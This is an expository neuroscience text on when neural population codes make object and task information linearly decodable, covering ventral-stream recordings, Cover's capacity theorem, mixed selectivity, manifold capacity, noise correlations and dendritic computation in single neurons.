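The study has two main limitations. First, the team recorded the sites one after another but combined the responses as if they were simultaneous. This leaves out the noise that neurons often share when they respond together, which can make decoding easier or harder. Second, the comparison with V1 used simulated cells rather than recordings. DiCarlo and Cox report that the same linear classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size, which at least shows that the classifiers alone were not untangling the object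 manifolds. How impressive it is to separate 77 objects with 256 sites also depends on how many manifolds a linear readout could separate anyway. The next section covers this quantity, called manifold capacity.

DiCarlo and Cox argued from the early timing that a quick glance leaves no time for signals to travel from IT back to V1 and up again. But later recordings by Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, showed that some images take longer. For many images that were hard for artificial networks with no feedback connections, object identity became linearly decodable in IT only 150 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The networks explained about half of the image-driven variation in IT's earliest responses but less than a fifth of it in that later period. The extra time probably allows neurons to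 exchange signals within or between areas, so some untangling may depend on these exchanges as well as on a one-way series of stages.

### From V4 to IT

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared how well populations of neurons in V4 and IT discriminated between images, to find out what a single step of the ventral stream contributes. The two areas did about equally well on natural images but differed when the researchers changed the images in controlled ways.

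One change was to scramble the images while preserving many of their local statistics. This affected IT much more than V4, as we would expect if IT neurons respond to combinations of features that scrambling breaks up. The other was to show objects in new positions, at new sizes and against new backgrounds. IT responses distinguished these objects better than V4 responses did. So both selectivity and tolerance increased from V4 to IT, even though the two areas encoded the original images about equally well.

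Rust and DiCarlo traced the gain in tolerance to two properties of single neurons. IT neurons were less sensitive to changes in the view, partly because each one responds to a larger area of the image. They were also better at keeping the same ranking of responses to different objects when the view changed. For example, a neuron might fire at 20 spikes per second for a car, 10 for a face and 5 for a cup. If moving the objects halves all three rates, the neuron still fires most for the car and least for the cup. A weighted sum of the responses of many such neurons can still pick out the car. If the ranking changed with position, the weights that worked in one place would fail in another.

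A population can also be tolerant when its individual neurons are not. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* describes an example from V4. Most V4 sites respond more to natural-looking texture than to noise, but they also respond to contrast, so high-contrast noise can drive a site as strongly as low-contrast texture. Once the direction in response space that corresponded to contrast was removed, a linear decoder could reliably tell low-contrast texture from high-contrast noise. This works because the sites differ in how much they prefer texture, so a weighted sum can cancel the effect of contrast and keep some of the effect of texture.

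### What happens to position, size and pose

Textbooks have often described the ideal IT neuron as one that responds to a particular object and ignores everything else about the view. If all IT neurons were like this, each object manifold would collapse to a single point. Identity would be easy to read out, but IT would have no information about the object's position, size or orientation.

DiCarlo and Cox pointed out that untangling can flatten the manifolds and move them apart without collapsing them. In the ring example, the sum of the four pair neurons indicates only that A is present, but their individual responses also indicate where it is. A readout with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 gives A's identity, while another with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can use the same neurons at the same time to give its position.

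Hung and colleagues had already found that a linear readout of IT could recover an object's size and position, whatever the object was, but they tested only three sizes and three positions. In 2016, Ha Hong and colleagues showed monkeys objects on complex backgrounds over a broad range of positions, sizes and poses, and fitted linear readouts to estimate these properties as well as the object's category. Every property they measured was more linearly decodable from IT than from earlier areas of the ventral stream. This included position, which researchers had often thought of as low-level information.

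An object's position on a cluttered background is harder to decode linearly from V1 than from IT, although V1 neurons respond to much smaller parts of the image. On a blank screen, a decoder could easily find an object from V1 activity, since the active neurons are the ones that respond to the object's location. On a cluttered background, edges activate V1 neurons all over the image. To find a car, a decoder has to work out which edges belong to it, and that takes much of the same processing as recognising it. The object's position is therefore still implicit in V1, even though V1 may have more precise information about where each edge is.

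Hong found that the ventral stream makes position, size and pose easier to read out along with identity, which is strong evidence against the idea that it discards everything except identity. A layered artificial network built on simple computational principles produced the same pattern across its stages, so the brain may not need a separate mechanism for each property. But the result doesn't show that IT keeps all the information about the image, because the total can fall along the ventral stream while these properties become more linearly decodable, as orientation did in the V1 simulation.

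### Finding the object you are looking for

Which information is useful also depends on the animal's task. Suppose a monkey is looking for either a car or a cup. The target is present when the monkey sees the object it is looking for, and absent otherwise. This is XOR with the answers reversed, so if one neuron signals the object seen and another signals the object sought, a linear readout of the two can't be right for all four combinations of object seen and object sought. It could be if one neuron fired only when the monkey saw the car while looking for the car, and another only when it saw the cup while looking for the cup.

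In *Signals in inferotemporal and perirhinal cortex suggest an "untangling" of visual target information*, Pagan, Urban and colleagues (2013) recorded from IT and perirhinal cortex as macaques searched for targets among other images. Perirhinal cortex is next to IT and receives its main input from it. The two areas contained similar total amounts of information about whether the target was in view, but more of it was linearly decodable in perirhinal cortex.

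Total information was similar in the two areas, so a change of format is the more likely explanation for the better linear decodability in perirhinal cortex. If the perirhinal recordings had been less noisy, or if the area had received extra information from elsewhere, the total should have been higher there too. Rust (2013), in *The neural mechanisms involved in finding objects and switching between targets*, proposed that visual and target information first combine in or before IT in a tangled form, and that perirhinal cortex then untangles them.

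The two areas may not be so clearly divided. Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, note that IT also contains target match signals, mixed with information about the object's identity. If a match and a change of object move the population response in different directions, a linear readout can still separate them, using one weighted sum to detect the match and another to identify the object.

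## When is linear decodability too easy to mean much?

A linear readout can succeed for reasons that have little to do with untangling. Researchers often record from more neurons than the number of stimuli they show. Some weighted sum of the neurons' responses can then reproduce almost any division of the stimuli into two groups, including divisions that mean nothing to the animal. The strength of the evidence from a successful decoder depends on the number of neurons, the number of experimental conditions, and whether the test includes conditions that were not used to fit the decoder.

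### Counting what a flat boundary can do

Suppose P points lie in a space with N axes, and each point gets a label of yes or no. There are 2^P possible labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the number that a flat boundary through the origin can produce:

C(P, N) = 2 × Σ (P − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to N − 1

Here "P − 1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of P − 1. The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Randomly scattered points almost always meet this condition.

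Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Each labelling of the first P points that a boundary can produce extends to two labellings of P + 1 points if one such boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. Otherwise it extends to only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a particular point removes one degree of freedom, so C(P, N − 1) of the old labellings extend to two. This gives C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1). A single point has two labellings, and applying this equation repeatedly from there produces the sum.

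A free threshold works like one more weight, attached to an input that is always 1. For two neurons with a threshold, N is therefore 3, and a linear readout can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. The other two are XOR and its reverse.

If P is no larger than N, a linear readout can produce every labelling. At P = 2N it can produce exactly half of them, which is why Cover proposed two points per weight as the natural capacity of a linear readout. The change around that value is abrupt when N is large:

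| Points per weight (P/N) | Share of labellings, N = 10 | Share of labellings, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3% | under 0.001% |

### New trials of old conditions

Cross-validation keeps a readout from getting credit for fitting the noise in particular trials, but not for decoding an arbitrary grouping of the stimuli. Suppose an experimenter records 100 neurons while a monkey sees eight pictures 20 times each. The 160 trials form only eight clusters in response space. If the clusters are small and far apart, a readout can be trained to label pictures 1, 4, 6 and 7 "yes" and the other four "no", and it will label new trials of the same pictures correctly even if the grouping has no meaning.

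Shuffling the labels among trials doesn't expose the problem either. It gives different labels to trials of the same picture, which no readout can learn, so any consistent grouping of the pictures will do better than the shuffled labels. A more informative control is to keep all trials of a picture together and group the pictures differently. Hung and colleagues did this in IT when they tested random sets of pictures.

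Cover also studied how a readout classifies points outside its training set. He called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries both fit all the training points but give the new one different labels. With n neurons, a free threshold and random labels, every new point is ambiguous until there are more training points than neurons. In a large population, nearly all new points remain ambiguous until there are about 2n training points. Beyond that, the ambiguous share is roughly n/(P − n), where P is the number of training points, so it is still one half when P = 3n. Cover noted that points in a real category may cluster together, unlike points labeled at random. When a readout fitted to a few conditions does well on new ones, such clustering is probably the reason, which makes the result more interesting than a high score on the conditions it was fitted to.

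### Mixed selectivity

Having more neurons than conditions doesn't guarantee that every grouping of the conditions is linearly decodable. The formula assumes that the average responses are in general position, and they may not be, which can happen when some neurons' rates are weighted sums of other neurons' rates. Whether a real population uses the available dimensions has to be measured.

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues tested this with recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects in sequence, drawn from a set of four. It then had to either recognise the sequence or recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects for each, and two tasks, there were 24 conditions. There are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, ways to label each of these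 conditions yes or no.

Many of the neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning their response to a combination was not just the sum of separate responses to its parts. One cell responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. The researchers estimated how many of the 2^24 groupings a linear readout could reproduce on held-out trials, and took the base-2 logarithm as the population's dimensionality. The dimensionality reached its maximum of 24 during the delay after the second object. It stayed below 8 for simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task. The average responses of any number of such neurons can vary in only seven independent directions, one for the task and three for each of the two objects. The largest populations included artificial neurons, which the researchers made by swapping the object labels in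 real recordings.

They also added noise to the neurons' responses until no neuron's average firing rate differed between the two tasks. A linear readout could still recover the task, especially late in the trial, because the neurons' responses to individual combinations still differed.

Rigotti and colleagues regarded high dimensionality as an advantage because a downstream neuron could learn any yes-or-no response to the 24 conditions by changing its weights, without any change in the prefrontal population. This seems right, but if all 16.8 million groupings are linearly decodable, a researcher who decodes one of them learns very little about that grouping in particular. Such broad decodability may be common, since *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* reports near-maximal linear separability in every cortical region it examined.

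The monkeys' errors suggest that dimensionality matters for behaviour. In the recall task, it was near its maximum of 12 on correct trials and clearly lower on error trials, although a readout could still identify both objects just as well. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the neurons' mixed selectivity. It was correlated with the errors but may not have caused them. Mixed selectivity may also exist for reasons other than helping linear readouts. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues that it also makes codes more reliable under noise, whether or not the decoder is linear.

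### Testing on conditions the readout has not seen

A harder test is to fit the readout to some conditions and score it on others. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call the result cross-condition generalisation performance. For a variable such as context, they fit the readout to some of the conditions from each context, test it on the rest, and average over different choices of held-out conditions.

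Suppose an experiment has two contexts, each with a rewarded and an unrewarded picture. We fit a readout of context to the rewarded pictures and test it on the unrewarded ones.

| Population | Groupings that are linearly decodable | Context readout on unrewarded pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Four neurons, each active in one condition | All | Chance |
| Neuron 1 signals context, neuron 2 signals reward | All except XOR | Perfect |
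| The same two, plus a neuron that fires at 0.5 × r1 × r2 | All | Perfect |

In the top row, the fitted readout uses only the two neurons that respond to rewarded pictures. Both are silent for unrewarded pictures, so the total is the same in both contexts. In the bottom row, the fitted readout is r1 + 0.5r3 with a threshold of 0.625. The totals for the unrewarded pictures are 0 and 1, which are on the correct sides of the threshold. A population can therefore be flexible enough to support every grouping and still generalise. If the third neuron responded much more strongly, the readout would fail to generalise.

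Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Each of two contexts had its own rules for which action was correct and which images led to a reward. The context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After experiencing the new rules for at least one image, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they had apparently learned that the rules changed together.

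Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Linear readouts could decode nearly all 35 groupings in every area, with an average accuracy of 70 to 75% around the time the image appeared and 88 to 89% shortly afterwards. Far fewer groupings generalised across conditions, and around the time the image appeared, those that generalised best were mostly the groupings by context, reward and action.

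Ordinary accuracy could be high with or without cross-condition generalisation. After the image appeared, a readout of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex identified the context with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex just before the response to the image, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, and cross-condition generalisation was about 80%.

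Bernardi and colleagues also applied their method to an artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. All 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups were linearly decodable from the network's last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%, so ordinary decoding would not have revealed which two the network had learned to report. Only those two generalised across conditions.

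The link with behaviour is less clear. On the monkeys' error trials, cross-condition generalisation for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex, all statistically significant drops. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, but these estimates were much more uncertain and the drops were not significant. Both measures may have fallen by similar amounts, so the data don't establish that generalisation tracks performance better than ordinary decoding does.

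A failure to generalise across conditions also doesn't mean that information is implicit. A neuron that had learned from all eight conditions could have read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in one step. The test also requires the population to represent what the different conditions of a context have in common. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports this kind of format in the prefrontal cortex, where a readout of whether two numbers were the same or different worked on pairs of numbers that were not in its training set.

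### How many manifolds fit

Cover's result is about single points, but to recognise an object, a readout must put the object's whole manifold on one side of the boundary. In 2018, SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky extended capacity to manifolds. Manifold capacity is the number of manifolds per neuron at which a linear readout can produce half of all labellings that give every point on a manifold the same label. When each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, as in Cover's result.

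Capacity depends on the manifolds' shape. In the extreme case, each manifold extends indefinitely in D directions. The weight vector must be orthogonal to all of these directions, because otherwise moving far enough along one of them would carry a point across the boundary. If the manifolds are oriented at random, P of them take up PD dimensions. That leaves N − PD dimensions for separating P points, which is possible for half the labellings when P = 2(N − PD). The capacity P/N is then 2/(2D + 1), or about 0.67 for lines and 0.29 for manifolds with three dimensions. Real manifolds have a limited size, so their capacity lies between this value and 2, the capacity for single points. A smaller radius and a lower dimension both raise it. Caglar (2025) lists radius, dimension and alignment as the properties that predict capacity.

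Hung and colleagues distinguished 77 objects using recordings from 256 sites. If each object were a single point, separating them would be trivial because there are more sites than points. If each object instead had an indefinitely large three-dimensional manifold, the capacity would be about 73 objects, slightly fewer than the 77 they used. This comparison is rough because capacity concerns random groupings, whereas picking out one object from many is usually easier.

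*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes a way to estimate capacity by simulation. The researcher projects the responses onto a random lower-dimensional subspace, gives the manifolds random labels, and checks whether a flat boundary can separate the manifolds by label. The estimate is the number of manifolds divided by the smallest number of dimensions at which separation succeeds at least half the time. If 50 manifolds need 100 dimensions, the capacity is 0.5. Two populations can both allow perfect decoding from all their neurons and still differ greatly in capacity.

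Uri Cohen and colleagues (2020) used the theory to show that capacity rises through the layers of trained image-recognition networks. In *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the theory designed for experimental data to recordings from several species and tasks. They found untangling along the cortical hierarchy and elsewhere.

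Later extensions moved beyond arbitrary yes-or-no labels. In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026), each manifold has a numerical value, such as an object's position, and capacity depends on how much error the readout may make. For single points with no error allowed, the capacity is 1 rather than 2, because N weights can match arbitrary values at only N points. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) instead considered families of related tasks and tested their theory on recordings from the macaque ventral stream. According to the Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, the published version has a formula that uses four geometric properties of the population to predict how well a readout will generalise.

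Repeated responses to a single stimulus also form a cloud that we can treat as a manifold. People and monkeys get better at a visual task with practice, and Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues (2025) attributed this improvement mainly to these clouds shrinking as responses vary less from trial to trial.

### Noise that neurons share

Adding neurons makes more groupings separable, but it may not make the readout much more accurate on single trials. If n neurons respond identically to a stimulus and each has independent noise with variance σ², averaging them reduces the variance to σ²/n. If every pair of neurons also has a noise correlation of c, the variance of the average is

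σ² × [c + (1 − c)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With c = 0.1, a hundred neurons are about as good as nine independent ones, and even a million are no better than ten independent ones.

Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding*, studied this limit using recordings of 30 neurons in the guinea pig auditory midbrain whose firing rates depended on how similar the sounds at the two ears were. In simulated populations made of copies of one neuron, even weak noise correlations made the best linear readout's accuracy level off as neurons were added. In populations built from the different recorded neurons, accuracy kept growing in proportion to the number of neurons. Four of the 30 neurons fired less as the sounds became more similar, so a readout can subtract their activity from that of the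 others, which cancels shared noise and preserves the signal. Smaller differences between neurons help in the same way.

The researchers added the correlations by computer because they had not recorded the neurons simultaneously. Real shared noise could be harder to cancel. If noise changes every neuron's rate exactly as a small change in the stimulus would, no decoder of any kind can tell the two apart. Even a small amount of this "information-limiting" noise limits accuracy, no matter how many neurons the decoder uses.

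Positive correlations can also help. In *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014) modelled two pools of neurons, each preferring one of two stimuli. Correlations between the pools narrowed the response clouds along the direction that distinguished the stimuli and stretched them along an irrelevant one. With fewer than a hundred neurons, correlations of only 0.01 to 0.03 cut the error rate by orders of magnitude. Stronger correlations within a pool had the opposite effect.

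Rigotti and colleagues, like Hung and colleagues, combined neurons they had not recorded simultaneously, so their results leave out noise shared between neurons. Extrapolating such results to thousands of neurons is risky, because information-limiting noise may be too weak to notice in a small population yet dominate in a large one.

### Replacing the verdict with a curve

A decoder's accuracy depends on both the quality of the population's format and the amount of training data, and a single score can't separate them. Suppose decoders for two areas both reach 90% accuracy with 5,000 training images, but one also reaches 90% with only 50. The areas would look equal if compared only at 5,000 images. Plotting accuracy against the number of training images shows which area would let an animal learn a new category from less experience.

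Researchers can also vary the decoder's complexity. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, pointed out that the training set affects how complex a decision boundary a classifier can learn, so ordinary cross-validated scores can mislead. They used kernel analysis, in which one setting controls how complex the fitted function may be, from effectively linear to flexible enough to pass through every training point. For each setting, they left out one image at a time and measured how well the function predicted its category. A representation's format is good if a simple function can predict the categories accurately.

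The researchers used 1,960 images, with 40 views of each of 49 objects on varied backgrounds, and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. Models of V1 and V2 scored close to zero however complex the decoder was. The images determined these models' responses, but 1,960 examples were too few for the decoder to learn how to extract the categories. The best artificial networks of the time matched IT after the researchers equalised the number of features and the amount of noise.

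The curve still depends on the family of decoders. Kernel analysis measures complexity by how sharply the fitted function can bend, not by how many further processing stages a brain would need. A function might look complicated on this scale even though one extra layer of neurons could compute it easily. A weighted sum is simple, but it might require more inputs than any real neuron receives.

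## Do real neurons read their inputs linearly?

The linear criterion assumes that the next neuron only adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. But most of a cortical neuron's inputs arrive on its thin dendritic branches, where they affect each other before reaching the cell body. A real neuron also has a restricted set of inputs and can't give them arbitrary weights.

### How inputs combine on a branch

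Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Each one receives thousands of excitatory synapses, spread over branches called dendrites (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2016, *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*). An active synapse releases glutamate, which opens channels in the dendrite's membrane. Positive ions flow in and raise the local membrane potential. The change spreads along the branch to the cell body, or soma, and the neuron fires if the potential there rises far enough.

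If every input added a fixed amount of voltage, the soma would receive a weighted sum. But inputs through AMPA receptors, which carry the fast part of the excitatory current, add up to less than that, because the current shrinks as the local potential approaches about 0 mV, where it stops. Suppose a patch of dendrite rests at −75 mV, and each active synapse has a fifth of the conductance of the resting membrane. One synapse then raises the potential by 75 × 0.2/1.2 = 12.5 mV. Two synapses raise it by 75 × 0.4/1.4, or about 21.4 mV, rather than 25 mV.

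NMDA receptors have the opposite effect. Glutamate opens them too, but near the resting potential magnesium ions block most of their current, and the block weakens as the potential rises. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) models this block with an equation in which the receptors have about 1% of their full conductance at −75 mV, 14% at −40 mV and 43% at −20 mV. The current through an active receptor is therefore about seven times larger at −40 mV than at −75 mV, even though −40 mV is closer to the potential at which the current stops.

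Each active synapse thus makes its neighbours more effective. If enough neighbouring synapses are active within a few tens of milliseconds, the incoming current raises the potential, which weakens the block and lets in still more current. This produces an NMDA spike, a large and fairly long rise in potential mostly confined to one branch, and the soma receives a weakened version.

To measure how inputs add up, experimenters can release glutamate with a laser at chosen points along a dendrite while recording from the soma. They stimulate each point separately, then all of them at almost the same time. Summation is supralinear if the combined response is larger than the sum of the separate ones. *Supralinear dendritic integration in murine dendrite-targeting interneurons* reports supralinear summation in mouse interneurons, so it is not limited to pyramidal cells. Fogel and Ujfalussy (2026)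 activated between 1 and 30 synapses on one branch of a simulated hippocampal pyramidal neuron (*Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics*). The response followed an S-shaped curve and exceeded the sum of the separate responses once the number of synapses passed a threshold specific to that branch.

### The neuron as a two-layer network

In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel proposed that a pyramidal neuron works like a small network with two layers. If the neuron has m branches, its output is

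y = g(a1 s(u1) + a2 s(u2) + ... + am s(um))

Here uj is the weighted sum of the inputs to branch j, s is an S-shaped function, aj is the strength of the branch's effect on the soma, and g is the soma's own threshold function. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes the branches as the network's hidden layer and the soma as its output layer. If s were a straight line, the expression inside g would reduce to a single weighted sum and the neuron would be a linear readout. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* applies a similar model to inhibitory basket cells, in which some branches sum their inputs supralinearly and others sublinearly.

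A two-layer neuron can solve the four-cell retina from the earlier sections, where object A activates two neighbouring cells in a ring and object B activates two opposite cells. Suppose the neuron has four branches, and each branch receives one synapse from each of two neighbouring cells. A branch contributes 1 to the total when one of its synapses is active and 3, rather than 2, when both are.

| Retinal response | Object | Branches 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–1 | Total at the soma |
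|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | A | 3 1 0 1 | 5 |
| 0110 | A | 1 3 1 0 | 5 |
| 0011 | A | 0 1 3 1 | 5 |
| 1001 | A | 1 0 1 3 | 5 |
| 1010 | B | 1 1 1 1 | 4 |
| 0101 | B | 1 1 1 1 | 4 |

A threshold of 4.5 separates the objects perfectly. With linear branches, every total would be 4. By the linear criterion, object identity is only implicit in this retina, yet one neuron with ordinary excitatory synapses could extract it. The placement of the synapses also matters. If each branch instead received its inputs from two opposite cells, the neuron would respond more to B.

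The same kind of neuron can't compute XOR. If all the synapses are excitatory and s always rises with its input, an extra active input can't lower the total. But XOR requires the total to fall when the second input joins the first, because the answer must change from yes to no. The neuron would need inhibition, or a branch that responds less when its input gets stronger.

### Dendrites that respond less to stronger input

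Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found such a response in slices of human cortex. They recorded from the dendrites of pyramidal neurons and discovered a kind of calcium spike that was largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to trigger it and smaller when the stimulus was stronger. In the equation that Li and colleagues took from this work, a calcium spike that starts at the threshold of −36 mV has its full strength. A spike that starts 10 mV above the threshold has 43% of that strength, and one that starts 20 mV above it has 18%.

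Gidon and colleagues concluded that these spikes let a single dendrite classify inputs that are not linearly separable. They recorded the response to stronger stimuli in real cells, but they demonstrated XOR in a computer model based on those recordings. The neuron's output may also differ from the dendrite's XOR response. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a simulated human neuron whose dendrite produces calcium spikes when either of two input pathways is active but not when both are. The soma, however, fires when either or both are active. The next neurons receive only the soma's spikes, so the cell's output to them is OR, which a linear readout can compute.

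Li and colleagues found conditions in which the XOR response does reach the soma. They gave three simulated human neurons steady but irregular input, so that the synapses were active at different times. Either pathway alone made the neuron fire, but both together held its potential so high that it could no longer spike, a state known as depolarisation block. At both 10 and 40 inputs per second per synapse, the XOR response appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs with different random inputs.

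The response failed completely when all the synapses in a pathway were active at once, because the potential then fell back too quickly. The response also depended on the input rate. In one simulation, 140 active synapses made the neuron fire when the input rate was 10 per second but silenced it when the rate was 40. The same synapses can therefore produce a different output if the input neurons all fire faster, which would be a serious drawback for a readout. Li and colleagues describe 40 per second as strong sustained input rather than typical background activity, and they say the full effect still needs testing in real neurons.

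### The network needed to imitate one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They simulated a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex, including its branches and many types of ion channel, and gave it random synaptic input. They trained artificial networks to predict the cell's membrane potential and spikes, millisecond by millisecond.

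| Simulated neuron | Smallest network reported to fit well | Score for predicting spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neuron that adds its inputs and fires at a threshold | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Full layer 5 cell | 7 layers of 128 channels | 0.991 |

The score is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above one without a spike, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the NMDA receptors reduced the number of layers the network needed from seven to one, which suggests that the receptors cause most of the complexity. Even without the receptors, a single hidden unit was not enough. In a different simulated cell, four hidden units were enough for a single branch with nine synapses and NMDA receptors.

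Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) reported the result as five to eight layers. The number depends on how close a fit is required. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the networks' accuracy had almost stopped improving at four layers. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, since their training method may have missed a smaller network that fits just as well.

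Despite this result, a neuron may be unable to learn everything a seven-layer network can. Training adjusts all the weights of an artificial network, but Beniaguev and colleagues point out that learning in the neuron would change only the synapses, which correspond to the network's first layer, and leave the rest of the function fixed. A function can also be hard to imitate without being useful for recognising anything. To find out what the neuron can read, researchers would have to choose useful tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and test which ones it can learn by changing only its synapses.

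### Summation under lifelike input

Reviews of dendrites often emphasise their nonlinear properties. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite*, for example, describes a neuron's spike as the last step in "a cascade of non-linear operations". But much of the evidence comes from brain slices, where experimenters activate a few synapses on an otherwise quiet cell. In a living brain, hundreds of synapses across the whole dendritic tree are active at once.

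Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, found that how a neuron sums its inputs in a slice experiment is a poor predictor of how it responds to lifelike input. They simulated a pyramidal neuron from layer 2/3 of the mouse visual cortex with different proportions of NMDA receptors. When they activated up to 40 neighbouring synapses in quick succession, as in a slice experiment, one version summed its inputs supralinearly, another almost linearly and a third sublinearly. Under lifelike input to more than 800 synapses, the versions responded almost identically, apart from a slight constant offset.

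They had tuned this input so that the potentials in the simulated dendrites matched recordings from living mice. They then tested how well simpler models predicted the potential at the soma. A model that summed all the inputs linearly, with or without one nonlinear function applied to the total, explained about 90% of the variance. A model with 23 nonlinear subunits in six layers explained 91.5%. For a simulated hippocampal pyramidal cell, a model with one subunit explained more than 90%, and one with five subunits in two layers explained more than 95%. Linear summation explained 95% for a cerebellar granule cell, which is small and has simple dendrites.

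Active dendrites can therefore strongly affect a neuron's response without making it very nonlinear. In the layer 2/3 cell, the NMDA receptors and other voltage-dependent channels mainly made the response to each excitatory input larger and longer. The cell still summed its inputs, but with different weights and timing.

These results support the linear approximation, but a model that explains 90% of the variance may not show what a neuron can distinguish. In the ring example, if all 16 possible patterns of activity in the four retinal cells are equally common, the best linear model explains 97% of the variance in the total at the soma. Yet it predicts the same total, 5, for all six responses to A and B, so it misses the difference that lets the neuron tell them apart. A real neuron might lose such a small difference in noise, but a good linear fit over all inputs doesn't show that the neuron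 acts as a linear readout for the few inputs that matter in a particular task.

Predicting membrane potential rather than spikes raises a related problem. Ujfalussy and colleagues turned off the soma's spikes for their main analysis. Models with more subunits were better at predicting large rises in the potential, which are most likely to make a neuron fire. The simulated cell fired at most once or twice per second, so these moments make up a small part of the recording.

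The 2026 simulation by Fogel and Ujfalussy also had mixed results. They modelled a hippocampal place cell, which fires when an animal is in a particular location, and gave it 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs like those it might receive as the animal runs along a track. About 90% of the spike-like events in the dendrites were local, each affecting 1.8 of the cell's 153 branches on average. Nevertheless, a single pattern shared by the whole tree explained about 70% of the variance in the branches' potentials, mainly because the soma's own spikes travel back into the dendrites. The shared pattern is therefore not evidence that the inputs add up linearly. Many local events had little effect on the soma, but some triggered its spikes.

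Recordings from living animals also indicate that these events can affect what a neuron responds to. Ujfalussy and colleagues cite experiments in which visual stimuli produced long rises in the potential of dendrites in the mouse visual cortex, and these made the neurons more selective for orientation. There is no comparable evidence for the human calcium spikes. Matthew Larkum, who worked on the 2020 study, said in a news report republished by ECN Berlin that researchers don't know how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active. A recording of a neuron's output together with the activity of all its synapses in a behaving animal would settle the matter. None existed in 2018, so Ujfalussy and colleagues had to use a simulation.

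### Limits on a real neuron's weights

Connections in the brain are typically sparse, as *Use and usability* points out, so a neuron usually can't read a whole population as a fitted decoder does. For instance, *A transformation from temporal to ensemble coding* models the piriform cortex, an area that processes smells, with connections chosen to match experimental measurements. In the model, each pyramidal cell receives input from about 50 randomly chosen mitral cells, which carry the output of the olfactory bulb. The model's numbers imply about 22,500 mitral cells in total, so 50 is about 0.2% of them.

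Suppose that each mitral cell's average responses to two smells differ by a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise, and that the noise is independent between cells. A linear readout of all 22,500 cells would almost never make a mistake, while a readout of 50 cells would be right about 64% of the time. The information would be explicit for an experimenter who recorded every mitral cell but barely available to any one pyramidal cell. A later neuron could recover it in a second step by combining many pyramidal cells. If the mitral cells share noise, reading only 50 of them loses much less accuracy, because extra cells then add little.

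A decoder can have fewer inputs than a real neuron. Many recordings cover a few hundred neurons, while a pyramidal cell has thousands of synapses. A more common problem than having too many inputs is that there may be no single neuron that receives input from all the recorded cells.

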